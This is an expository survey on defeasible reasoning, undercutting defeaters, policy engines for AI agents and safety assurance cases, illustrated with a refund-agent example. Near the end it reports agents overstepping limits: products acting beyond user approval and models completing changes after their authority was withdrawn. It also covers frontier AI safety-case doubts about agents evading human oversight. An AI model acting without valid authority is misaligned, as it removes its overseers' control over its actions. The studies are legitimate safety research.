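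### Forty manoeuvres in a driving simulator

In *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) tested a system that checks an automated vehicle's driving against the encoded rules. A driving simulator recorded the vehicle and its surroundings every 0.05 seconds. The system then used 694 predefined queries to determine which of the rules' conditions were true at each moment, for example by comparing the distance between two vehicles with a calculated safe distance. Finally, a program called Turnip applied the logic.

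The system classifies as illegal any manoeuvre that breaks a rule at any moment. In one example, a car took 11.1 seconds to overtake another on the right, which gave 222 moments to check. The system found a violation at the 118th, when the car failed to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, so it classified the whole manoeuvre as illegal.

The main experiment used eight traffic scenarios with five manoeuvres each. In every scenario, one manoeuvre was clearly legal, one was clearly illegal and three were borderline. For instance, if the calculated safe distance was 10 metres, a gap of 1 or 20 metres was a clear case and a gap of 9 or 11 metres was borderline. Thirty-two licensed drivers, eight of them driving instructors, watched videos of the manoeuvres and made 400 judgements in total. On average, they agreed with the system about 85% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline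 cases. When the system judged a manoeuvre illegal, they agreed about the reason 86% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline cases.

These figures are hard to interpret because the drivers were not a reliable standard. Some of them, including instructors, called a manoeuvre illegal just because it involved overtaking on the left, which Queensland allows in the situations that Rule 141 lists. Only a court could settle what the rules require, as Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper. Since most of the disagreements (95 of 122) concerned borderline manoeuvres, the experiment probably tested the thresholds for words like "safe" more than the handling of exceptions. Bhuiyan and colleagues do not report separate results for manoeuvres whose legality depended on an exception.

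The design also leaves little room for undercutting. Suppose the cameras show no approaching traffic, and the system infers that the driver has a clear view. A fogged lens would undercut that inference. But the system makes the inference in its queries, before the logic runs, so the logic receives "clear view" as a fact. The logic could account for the fogged lens only if the step from the camera image to "clear view" were one of its rules.

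### A defeater blocks the conclusion, not the inference

The name "defeater" invites confusion with Pollock's term. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) even introduces this kind of rule as an "(undercutting) defeater". The two do have something in common, since neither is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. But they have different targets, as the refund for the broken lamp shows:

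```
photo:    photoShowsDamage      ⇒ refundAllowed
approval: managerApproved       ⇒ refundAllowed
date:     photoPredatesDelivery ⇝ ¬refundAllowed
```

This works when the misdated photo is the only ground. The date rule applies and nothing outranks it, so the logic cannot prove that the refund is allowed. It also correctly doesn't prove that the refund is not allowed.

But suppose a manager has inspected the lamp and approved the refund. The approval rule now applies, but the logic can prove that the refund is allowed only if every applicable opposing rule is outranked. Nothing outranks the date rule, so the proof fails again. The defeater specifies only the conclusion it opposes, so it blocks the refund whatever argument is given for it.

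Ranking the approval rule above the date rule solves this case. But each additional ground that doesn't depend on the photo needs its own ranking, just as a forbid rule in Cedar has to list every such ground.

Sometimes the author wants to block the conclusion. The workshop paper's example of a defeater concerns "edge filtering", in which a motorcyclist passes traffic along the edge of the road. Riders need a particular type of licence to do this. If the rider doesn't have one, the defeater blocks the conclusion that the motorbike may edge filter. A missing licence matters whatever the argument for edge filtering, so this exception should block every such argument.

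To target one inference, the encoding needs a statement that belongs to that inference alone. In this version, "photoCounts" means that the photo is good evidence for the refund:

```
default1: ⇒ photoCounts
default2: ⇒ dateCounts
photo:    photoShowsDamage, photoCounts     ⇒ refundAllowed
approval: managerApproved                   ⇒ refundAllowed
date:     photoPredatesDelivery, dateCounts ⇝ ¬photoCounts
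clock:    cameraClockReset                  ⇝ ¬dateCounts
```

Now the date rule attacks "photoCounts". If the photo is the only ground, the logic can no longer prove one of the photo rule's premises, and the refund fails. A manager's approval still justifies the refund, because no rule attacks "refundAllowed" itself. If the camera's clock had reset, the logic discards the date rule and the photo counts again. The defeaters in this encoding are undercutters only because the author added a statement for each inference they can attack. These statements serve the same purpose as the rule names in ASPIC+.

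*On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) builds this into the logic by letting a rule have the negation of another rule as its conclusion. The formula ¬(α ⤳ β) means that α may no longer justify β, where the wavy arrow stands for an ordinary defeasible rule. For example, the fact that an object is under a red light can support "looking red may no longer justify being red". Other evidence of the object's colour is unaffected, and whoever writes the rules doesn't have to invent any names.

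### When the exception itself is in dispute

Defeasible logic also drops an exception when conflicting evidence leaves its condition unproved, which affects undercutters. *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning* (Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a malpractice case. A doctor who harms a patient is liable, but a higher-ranked rule exempts doctors who followed the medical guidelines. One expert testifies that Dr Mary harmed John and another that Mary followed the guidelines, so the logic concludes that Mary is not liable. Then the first expert adds that Mary did not follow the guidelines. The two statements about the guidelines cancel each other out, leaving it unproved that Mary followed them. The exemption therefore no longer applies, and the logic concludes that Mary is liable.

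This treatment of conflicts, called ambiguity blocking, is the default in defeasible logic. Under the alternative, ambiguity propagation, a disputed claim can still prevent other conclusions. Lam and colleagues report that the grounded extension corresponds to defeasible logic with ambiguity propagation and without team defeat.

In the refund encoding with "photoCounts", suppose that the photo is from 9 March, the shop's log dates the delivery to 14 March, and the courier's log dates it to 8 March. If neither log outranks the other, ambiguity blocking treats "the photo predates delivery" as unproved, so the date rule is discarded, the photo counts, and the shop pays. With ambiguity propagation, the conflict between the logs is enough to keep the photo from counting, and the refund waits until a person checks them.

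Ambiguity blocking makes sense in a court where the party who relies on an exception has to prove it. It is riskier in an AI agent's policy, because anyone who can add one contradictory record to the evidence can disable an undercutter. Under ambiguity propagation, such a record can instead hold up a justified action, but for payments this is usually the preferable error.

### AgenticRei: permissions that outrank prohibitions

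*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies deontic rules directly to AI agents. Its prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts an agent's action, reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, and evaluates it outside the language model. The verdict is "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", which means that no rule permitted the action. In preliminary measurements, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The prototype only simulates cryptographic credential checks.

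AgenticRei's policies can rank individual rules. In one example, an organization prohibits agents from exporting regulated data, but a higher-ranked rule permits it for an agent with a credential from the organization's compliance authority. In another, a bank prohibits its agent from making high-value payments by itself, but a permission based on the treasury's approval outranks that prohibition.

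Cedar can allow the same exports as AgenticRei, even though a forbid always wins in Cedar. An author can forbid exports "unless" the agent has a credential from the named authority, which works if the application supplies the verified issuer. Joshi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they contrast AgenticRei with Cedar and describe the export policy as inexpressible in engines with flat lists of rules. Cedar does lack a separate ranking that auditors can inspect and a higher authority can control. It also lacks duties that follow from a permission, such as having to notify the security chief after installing software.

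A ranking of rules cannot replace an undercutter by itself, because it only resolves conflicts between rules. Suppose a misdated photo is the only ground for a refund, and the policy has a permission based on the photo but no rule against the refund. Nothing conflicts with the permission, so it applies however low it ranks, and the shop pays the refund.

To use a ranking, the shop has to add a prohibition on refunds when the photo predates delivery. It can then rank the prohibition above the photo permission and the manager's approval above the prohibition. If one permission that outranks the prohibition is enough to allow a refund, this ranking gives the right result whether or not the manager approves. To cover reinstatement, the shop could add a permission for photos from cameras whose clocks had reset and rank it above the prohibition too.

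But the policy now contains a prohibition that nobody has reason to believe. When the photo is the only ground, the verdict is "prohibit", although "default-deny" would be accurate. The ranking also no longer measures strength, so anyone who later reads it as an order of reliability will misunderstand it. For example, if a courier's brief damage report is a separate ground, it has to outrank the prohibition too, however weak it is as evidence, because the photo's date has no bearing on it.

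AgenticRei does have a suitable rule for duties, called a "dispensation", which releases an agent from a duty without forbidding the act. In the bank's policy, a dispensation waives the duty to report a payment to the authorities when the other party is legally exempt, but the agent may still file the report. The shop needs an equivalent rule for permissions, one that withdraws a single permission without prohibiting the action, but Joshi and colleagues don't describe one.

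### Horty's excluded reasons

The philosopher John Horty describes a device of that kind in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He treats reasons as default rules with priorities, and a stronger reason can defeat a weaker one that conflicts with it. Undercutting instead excludes a rule from consideration. Each default rule has a name, as in ASPIC+, and the statement Out(d) means that the rule named d is excluded. A rule is "triggered" only if its premise holds and it is not excluded, and priorities matter only among triggered rules.

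In the refund case, three default rules are enough:

- d1: the photo shows damage → the refund is allowed
- d2: the photo predates delivery → Out(d1)
- d3: the camera's clock had reset → Out(d2)

The early date excludes d1 unless the clock has reset. In that case, d3 excludes d2, and d1 is triggered again. A manager's approval would be a fourth rule, which d2 doesn't refer to.

Horty connects this with Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding about his education. The cost of a school may be a strong reason against it, but the promise excludes that reason without being a reason for the school. Rule 407 similarly excludes the inference from "the owner repaired the stair" to "the owner had been negligent", however persuasive a jury might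 have found it.

A ranking of reasons can imitate exclusion if reasons below some threshold don't count and new facts can move a reason below it. The photo's early date would then move the photo below the threshold. But this requires a rule under which that date lowers the photo's rank, and such a rule is an undercutter in another notation.

### Language models as translators of law

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, estimate that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages of law a day by hand. They had language models translate part of an Australian code on how telephone companies must handle complaints, and compared the results with an expert's encoding of 52 rules and 69 basic conditions, such as "the complaint is urgent".

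The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but they were less accurate on whole rules. GPT-4o, given all the text at once, produced 36 rules, of which 29 (81%) matched the expert's in both premises and conclusion. Those 29 covered only 56% of the expert's 52 rules. OpenAI's o3, working on one passage at a time, matched 36 of the 52 (69%), but 21 of its 57 rules had no match. Some of the unmatched rules were reasonable readings that the expert had left out or written in a different form.

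Inconsistent names caused the errors that matter most for exceptions. For a complaint that can be resolved within 15 days, the expert always used one name, while the models switched between variants such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". The logic treats these as unrelated statements, so a conclusion under one name cannot support a rule that uses another. One clause allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models included compliance with those clauses as a condition but wrote no rule that could establish it, so that part of the exception could never apply.

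Horner and colleagues also left out the superiority relation, because few passages in their data needed it. But in the same clause, the general rule obliges the company to keep the complaint open, and the exception permits closing it with the customer's consent. Without the superiority relation to rank them, the two rules block each other, and the logic can derive neither the duty nor the permission.

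The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are probably better at keeping names consistent. The standard of comparison is a more lasting problem, because people encode the same law differently. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced people independently encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a shared list of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%.

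A company that uses a model to translate its written rules into a policy could also start with a fixed list of terms. A simple program could then flag every condition that no rule, tool or database supplies. This check would catch exceptions that can never apply, but not exceptions that the model attached to the wrong inference.

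## Doubts recorded in safety arguments: Assurance 2.0

In contract law, an agreement that meets the usual conditions is binding unless someone establishes an exception. Engineers who want to put an aircraft or a nuclear reactor into service must rule out the exceptions themselves. They set out their reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Assessors review the case and decide whether the system may go into service.

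*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a strict form of assurance case that handles undercutting defeaters differently from the legal and argumentation systems. For anything that could undercut a step of the argument, the developers add a premise to that step ruling it out, and they have to establish that premise. The argument can then be checked with ordinary logic.

### Claims, evidence and side-claims

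An Assurance 2.0 case has the form of a tree. At the top is a claim such as "the system is safe", which rests on more specific claims, and those rest on evidence such as test reports. There are only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by defining "safe".
- Substitution replaces a claim with a related one, such as a claim about reliability with one about test results.
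- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- Calculation works out a value in one claim from values in others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a piece of evidence to a claim about what was measured.

A step can also have a side-claim, a condition that has to hold for the lower claims to guarantee the higher one. If engineers split "the system is safe" into one claim per hazard, the side-claim is that they have found all the hazards and considered them in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the relationship as

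side-claim → (other subclaims → parent claim)

which is logically equivalent to

(side-claim ∧ other subclaims) → parent claim

A side-claim is logically just another premise, but it has its own name because it does a different job from the others.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive if possible, because a step whose premises only suggest its conclusion contains a doubt that nobody has identified. Developers who suspect a gap but can't yet describe it can add the side-claim "something missing here". No evidence supports this claim, so the case stays incomplete until someone resolves it.

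A finished case also has to be "indefeasible", meaning that its developers have answered objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. They can still accept a residual doubt, such as the chance that a system built to survive two faults suffers three, if they judge the risk small enough and record their decision. They also have to watch the total, since many small doubts of one kind may together be too great a risk.

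### Do the tests resemble real use?

Suppose the online shop wants to deploy a new refund agent. It has run 1,000 simulated conversations with customers, and the agent never paid an unjustified refund. The shop's case might go like this:

1. In 1,000 test conversations, the agent paid no unjustified refunds.
2. Side-claim: the test conversations resemble conversations with real customers.
3. In real use, the agent will pay an unjustified refund in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 conversations.
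4. The agent is safe to deploy, because the shop can afford that error rate.

The figure in the third claim comes from a standard calculation. An agent that made this mistake in 0.3% of conversations would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 independent tests without making it. A clean record is therefore good evidence of a lower error rate, but only for conversations like those tested.

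The first claim also needs careful wording. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that "passed N tests" could be true of a system that failed many others. The shop should state that these 1,000 conversations were consecutive and that it saw no failures in any others.

Now suppose someone notices that no simulated customer sent a misdated photo, although real customers do. This undercuts the inference from the test results to the agent's safety. It doesn't show that the agent is unsafe, because the agent might handle such photos well. In the assurance case, however, it is a reason to think that the second claim is false, so the undercutting defeater of the inference becomes a rebutting defeater of a premise.

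The case then no longer supports deployment. In ordinary logic, if A and B together imply C and B turns out to be false, C may still be true or false. An undercutting defeater leaves the conclusion open in the same way.

A safety case for an advanced AI model has the same structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a hypothetical argument that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Part of the argument is that the developer could quickly take the model offline. The evidence for this is a successful test of an emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test represented real conditions. The defeater is evidence that people won't follow the procedure under pressure. Barrett and colleagues describe this as potentially rebutting the side-claim, but without the side-claim it would undercut the inference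 from the test.

### Weighing the evidence

Someone still has to decide whether the evidence supports the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much more likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true than if it were false. One measure of this goes back to codebreaking in the Second World War:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

The evidence supports the claim if the value is positive, counts against it if the value is negative, and makes no difference if the value is zero. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, an object under red lights looks red whatever its colour, so both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is 0. A complete undercutter reduces the weight of the evidence to zero, while a partial one brings it closer to zero.

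Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges whether a system has passed its tests. Its developers validated the program on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The program's good record is just as likely whether or not it can judge the new requirements correctly, so the record is not evidence that it can.

Assurance 2.0 therefore keeps defeasible inference but moves it to the bottom of the tree, where people decide whether a piece of evidence is strong enough to count as a premise. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend making this decision with rough estimates such as "low" or "high", and a program that checks the logic has to take the decision as given.

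### An unanswered doubt is enough

While a case is in development or under review, anyone who doubts part of it can attach a defeater to that part. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) rates every claim as true, false or unsupported. A false defeater has no effect, but a true or unsupported one makes the claim it affects unsupported, even if there is no argument behind the doubt.

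In an example from Assurance 2.0, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. The defeater is that the parts work now but may soon fail. The electrician replies that the bulb is an LED, which lasts for years. This reply doesn't cover the switch or the wiring, so the defeater still stands and the claim that the light works is unsupported.

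Bloomfield and colleagues considered theories like Pollock's and Dung's, which are for deciding what to believe while some objections are unresolved, and decided against using them. When a safety case has unresolved objections, assessors want to know which parts still need work rather than draw conclusions from it. Defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are therefore temporary. Developers refute them, fix the problem or accept the risk, and any defeaters left in the finished case remain only as comments for later readers.

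This makes sense for a one-time decision that people have months to prepare. A policy engine has to decide on a refund immediately, with whatever evidence it has. If every unanswered doubt blocked an action, anyone allowed to raise doubts could stop the shop's refunds. *Certus* (2025) describes a less drastic approach for assurance cases, in which a defeater lowers confidence in a claim by an amount that depends on the defeater's credibility.

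The rule also causes trouble when a claim has more than one ground, because a defeater aimed at an argument makes its conclusion unsupported, whatever else supports it. If the photo and the manager's approval both lead directly to "the refund is justified", the photo's date blocks the refund despite the approval, as it does in a Cedar forbid rule. To prevent this, the shop could give each ground its own intermediate claim and join the two with "or". Assurance 2.0 allows such steps, but Bloomfield and colleagues see little use for them in positive arguments outside reusable templates. When engineers give two arguments for safety, they usually want assessors to have both.

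### Eliminative argumentation

Other safety engineers keep undercutting defeaters as a separate category. In eliminative argumentation, developers list the reasons to doubt a claim and try to eliminate them. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) uses much the same three types of defeater as ASPIC+: rebutting, undermining and undercutting.

They illustrate this with the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the keypad's markings are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is that the logs show no user errors. That evidence is open to four doubts:

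- Undermining: the logs are inaccurate.
- Undercutting: there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- Undercutting: the users were atypical.
- Undercutting: the conditions of use were atypical.

The last of these is the same doubt as the one about the shop's simulated conversations. Goodenough and colleagues treat it as a doubt about the rule "if no user errors were observed, the keypad markings are unambiguous". Assurance 2.0 would instead add "the conditions of use were typical" as a premise.

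Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated. The argument about the markings has six doubts at the most detailed level. Four have been eliminated, so confidence is "4|6", which they read as "4 out of 6" and do not treat as a fraction or a probability. The remaining two are the atypical users and the atypical conditions. The list of remaining doubts is more useful than the score, since one serious doubt can matter more than five trivial ones. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that people can inflate such counts by adding doubts that barely differ.

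The two methods require much the same evidence. To eliminate the doubt about atypical conditions, the developers have to show that the conditions were typical, and they have to show the same thing to support the side-claim. Distinguishing the types of defeater mainly helps people see what to do next. Inaccurate logs need checking, atypical conditions require new trials, and an ambiguous marking requires redesigning the keypad.

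Assurance 2.0 also allows eliminative arguments, in which a developer attaches the claim "the system is unsafe" to the claim "the system is safe" and then tries to refute every reason why it might be unsafe. This establishes safety only if the list of reasons is complete, which is the kind of condition side-claims are meant to state.

### Checking a drone's safety case with s(CASP)

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, translate Assurance 2.0 cases into answer set programming and check them with the s(CASP) solver. The solver starts from a query, such as whether the top claim holds, and works backwards through the rules. If it finds a proof, it displays the reasons. If it doesn't, the negated query produces an explanation of what went wrong.

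The author of a case first describes each statement as a property of some object in some environment, for example that the drone's software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. A program then turns evidence into facts and arguments into rules. In simplified form, a step with a defeater becomes:

```
parent_claim :- subclaims, side_claims, -defeater.
```

The minus sign means the solver must prove the defeater false. In the Datalog refund policy, the condition `not Undercut(g, a)` required only that the engine fail to prove the defeater. If a photo has no date, `not` lets the photo count, because nothing shows that it predates delivery. With the minus sign, the photo doesn't count until someone shows that it was taken after delivery. The term appears only in steps to which someone has attached a defeater, so the solver never has to refute doubts that nobody has raised.

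Murugesan and colleagues check six properties:

- The evidence and arguments prove the top claim, and no defeater is unresolved.
- The case uses reusable arguments, which they call theories, correctly.
- No statements contradict each other, such as "X is safe" and "X is hazardous".
- Each claim has the kinds of support it needs. A claim that software meets a testing standard, for instance, needs evidence about both test results and test coverage.
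- Every object of a given type has the properties it should.
- The theories used in the case are compatible.

Murugesan and colleagues illustrate the checks on a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone, on surveillance missions. One rule required every assessment of the drone to be complete, and the solver found that the case didn't state that the security assessment was complete. They also tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases and report positive feedback from authors and evaluators, but give no running times or counts of the errors found.

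The checks can show that a necessary statement is missing only if someone has written a rule that requires it. If no rule requires a claim based on tests to have evidence that the tests resemble real use, the solver won't detect that this evidence is missing. The solver also can't assess the quality of such evidence.

### Looking for doubts about AI systems

An assurance case is only as thorough as the search for objections to it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) and *CoDefeater* (2024) explored whether language models could help with this search. Models have improved so much since then that experiments with GPT-4 Turbo are now mostly of historical interest. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published cases, so that developers and reviewers can use the categories as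 a checklist. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company also look for flaws, because AI developers have blind spots about their own systems.

A long list of resolved defeaters can give a false impression of safety. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that developers can game audits if they don't document how they found, evaluated and resolved each defeater.

Recent safety cases for AI also leave some defeaters open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a case about AI agents under human oversight. The case includes the claim that such agents cannot cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the best humans. One defeater is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, however stealthy it is. The table marks this defeater as "Acknowledged, unresolved" and "High". Another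 is that an AI might use strategies no human would, in which case comparing it with humans would understate the risk. This is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt what the comparison shows without giving evidence that the AI is dangerous.

According to the paper, open defeaters are not evidence that the case will fail, which is reasonable for a case still in development. But under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the affected claims would remain unsupported, and the developers could not accept a serious doubt as residual.

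### What side-claims lose

Side-claims are attractive in a policy because they handle undercutting with ordinary premises. For example, a rule might allow a refund if the photo shows damage and was taken after delivery. This rule needs no theory of which arguments defeat which, and a solver can check it over all possible requests, as AWS does with Cedar. Before the agent starts acting on the evidence, the policy writer also has to think about when that evidence is good.

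The usual objection, that the author has to foresee every exception, applies to specific side-claims such as "the photo was taken after delivery", but not to general ones. "The test conversations resemble real ones" covers differences that nobody has thought of yet. But no engine can evaluate such a general claim from the facts in a request. A person or a model has to judge it and give the engine a bare "yes", which no rule can later undercut.

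Having to show that each exception is absent is a more serious drawback. The shop may refuse an honest customer because their phone removes dates from photos, even though nothing casts doubt on the claim.

Uncertainty also builds up as premises are added. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that developers could be that confident in claims about uncertain future events. The calculation assumes a single line of argument, and they suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

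Whoever writes a policy can choose between `not` and the minus sign separately for each exception, according to how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could get the missing evidence. For example, the shop might pay a $180 refund based on an undated photo, but refuse to deploy a new refund agent until someone has shown that its tests resemble real use.

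## Evidence that has gone out of date: reused skills and old approvals

Even if an online shop has shown that its tests resemble real use, the resemblance may not last. The shop might change its refund limits, or a supplier might update software that the refund agent relies on. The old test results would still be accurate, but they would be weaker evidence of how the agent behaves now.

Pollock thought nobody could reason about the world without a defeasible presumption that what was true earlier is still true. An agent that relies on last week's test or approval makes this presumption, and a relevant change since then undercuts it. If the shop updates its tax software, it should stop relying on its old test of the tax calculation, but it has no reason yet to think the calculation is wrong. *STALE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents' memories of their users, which later evidence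 often makes invalid without directly contradicting them.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that stores the strength of evidence separately from its freshness. Each record of a past check is linked to the exact code or data that the check relied on. If that content has changed, the system does not use the result, however strong the evidence was. This resembles the rule in ASPIC+ that an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of priorities.

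### When an old test still counts

Agents often save scripts or instructions that worked and reuse them later as "skills". Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, ask when past evidence about a skill justifies running it again. They propose a record with six parts, ⟨s, c, φ, E, A, D⟩:

- s is the exact version of the skill.
- c is the context in which the agent wants to use it, including its permissions, tools, and software and policy versions.
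- φ is the claim that needs support, such as "this skill may issue this refund".
- E is the dated evidence.
- A is the set of assumptions under which the evidence applies.
- D is the set of known or discoverable defeaters.

For each item of evidence e, someone also has to list the premises that the inference from e to φ depends on. Cho and Gupta call this list R(e, φ). Evidence from an old context c₁ remains admissible in a new context c₂ if two conditions hold:

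1. Under the stated assumptions, e supported φ in c₁.
2. Every premise in R(e, φ) still holds in c₂.

A check on a premise can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and only "true" satisfies the second condition. The premises work like the side-claims of Assurance 2.0, except that the system checks them again when the context changes.

In one example, tests have validated a skill for refunds of up to $100 in a region where refunds don't need a supervisor's approval. An agent now tries to use it for a $150 refund in a region where refunds do need approval. The old test of the request format still counts if the payment interface hasn't changed. But the test of the $100 limit isn't evidence about a $150 refund, and the finding that no approval was necessary doesn't apply in the new region. The changes in amount and region are undercutting defeaters, and each affects only some of the evidence.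 The new region's approval rule is a reason against paying without approval, so it is a rebutting defeater.

### Twelve checks on an invoice skill

Cho and Gupta illustrate how much rechecking could be avoided with the example of a skill that reconciles invoices. The skill has passed 12 checks, three in each of four areas: permissions, reading the source documents, calculating tax, and delivering the audit log. A new version of the tax software then rounds numbers differently. Only the three tax checks depend on the old rounding, so the other nine remain admissible.

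If each check costs k, repeating all of them costs 12k. Repeating only the tax checks costs 3k + h, where h is the cost of establishing which checks depend on what, plus any extra test of the whole process. The saving is

12k − (3k + h) = 9k − h.

At $20 per check, selective retesting saves money only if h is below $180.

The example is invented, and Cho and Gupta report no experiments. They concede that strong rules for tracking versions and dependencies might keep the same nine results with the same effort. Software engineers have long chosen which tests to rerun after a change. If existing methods work as well, the proposal's main value would be a common format for recording why old evidence still counts.

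Two other studies suggest how much precise tracking can save. Hsu and colleagues generated software projects with 96 behaviours each and then changed some of the code and data. The changes affected about 17 behaviours, but a system that tracked only which files had changed would have cast doubt on about 88. Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, found that reusing analyses of what an agent's action would do lowered the total cost by only 3.49% in a JavaScript version and 1.79% in a Python version, compared with rechecking everything. Precise tracking can therefore save many checks without saving much money. It is probably more worthwhile when a person has to repeat the check than when a program can do it in milliseconds.

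Wang also separates the evidence about an action from permission to carry it out. Suppose an analysis correctly predicts that a workflow will refund $73, and the limit is $80. A new colour theme on the staff dashboard affects neither the analysis nor the permission. If the shop lowers the limit to $40, the analysis is still correct but the refund is no longer allowed, so the change rebuts the conclusion without affecting the evidence.

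### A backup that nobody can restore

The condition for reusing evidence is only as reliable as the list of premises it checks. Cho and Gupta give the example of a backup skill whose test checks that the backup file exists and that its contents are uncorrupted. After a database upgrade changes how data are stored, the backups can no longer be restored. Both recorded premises still hold, and nobody had listed the ability to restore the backups as a premise, so the rule wrongly accepts the old test as evidence that the backups work.

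Cho and Gupta prove that evidence stays admissible if the list of premises is complete, every premise on it still holds, nobody has altered the skill or the evidence, and no other defeater applies. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and they say that the completeness assumption "carries most of the burden".

A cautious policy could reverse the default, so that any change to something the skill uses makes the evidence stale unless someone has recorded that the change is irrelevant. This would have caught the database upgrade, but it would also cause many unnecessary checks, as the file-level method did in Hsu and colleagues' projects. A policy author faces the same choice when deciding between `not` and the minus sign in a safety argument.

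Several pieces of evidence can also fail together. If one model decides what a skill should do, writes it, invents the tests and judges the results, a single misunderstanding of the goal undercuts all the favourable results. A policy that counts each result as a separate ground would overestimate the strength of its evidence.

### One complete justification at the moment of action

An approval can go out of date in seconds. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes between an action being acceptable when a system checks it and its approval still being valid when the system applies it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes "commit-time authorization" to close this gap. The service that makes the change must verify the justification and act in one indivisible step, so nothing can change between the check and the action.

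A justification can have five parts:

- The grant is an approval that is still in force and covers the exact action.
- The premises are facts that the approval depended on, such as the version of the order record.
- The dependencies are steps that have to finish first, such as a second worker's review.
- The binding shows that the request matches the approved action.
- Eligibility means that nobody has cancelled the branch of work that the action belongs to.

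Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and can require the others. If 𝒞 is the set of justifications offered for an action, the service may carry it out when

∃J ∈ 𝒞 such that J is valid.

The rule requires at least one justification to be complete and current. Suppose two managers separately approve the refund for the broken lamp and one then withdraws the approval. The withdrawal invalidates only that manager's justification, so the refund can go ahead. Unlike a Cedar forbid rule, this rule gives the right result without a list of the grounds that each withdrawal leaves intact.

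All the claims supporting an action have to come from the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. A careless program might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval was for the current version. Approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, although no approval in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this "evidence pooling" and prevents it by labeling every claim with the justification it belongs to. In the Datalog refund policy, the variable g prevents it by requiring the ground that supports the action to be the same one that nothing undercuts.

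This doesn't require a new policy language. Santos-Grueiro wrote the conditions for a single justification in Cedar and got the same decisions as a purpose-built evaluator in all 30 synthetic cases. Other code had to check signatures, find out which claims were current and try each justification in turn.

### Approvals that outlived their basis

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories in which an agent product did something that its user's approval or the operator's policy did not cover. The vendors had fixed all 17 flaws. In five, the product kept relying on an approval after a relevant change. For example, it would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten the script's contents. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action, for instance because the approval window left out some of a command's arguments.

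Only the first five advisories involve stale evidence. In the other 12, there was no valid ground to undercut. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, and the other four concern Cursor and Claude Code. The advisories show that these flaws occur in real products, but not how common they are.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they lose authority. In 18 tasks, an agent had to read records, prepare a change and write it to a service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it, or a condition behind it changed. The agent got no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task without authority when the service did not check for it.

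| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because they exclude runs in which Anthropic's API refused a request. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice happened because it sent the change before the notice could arrive.

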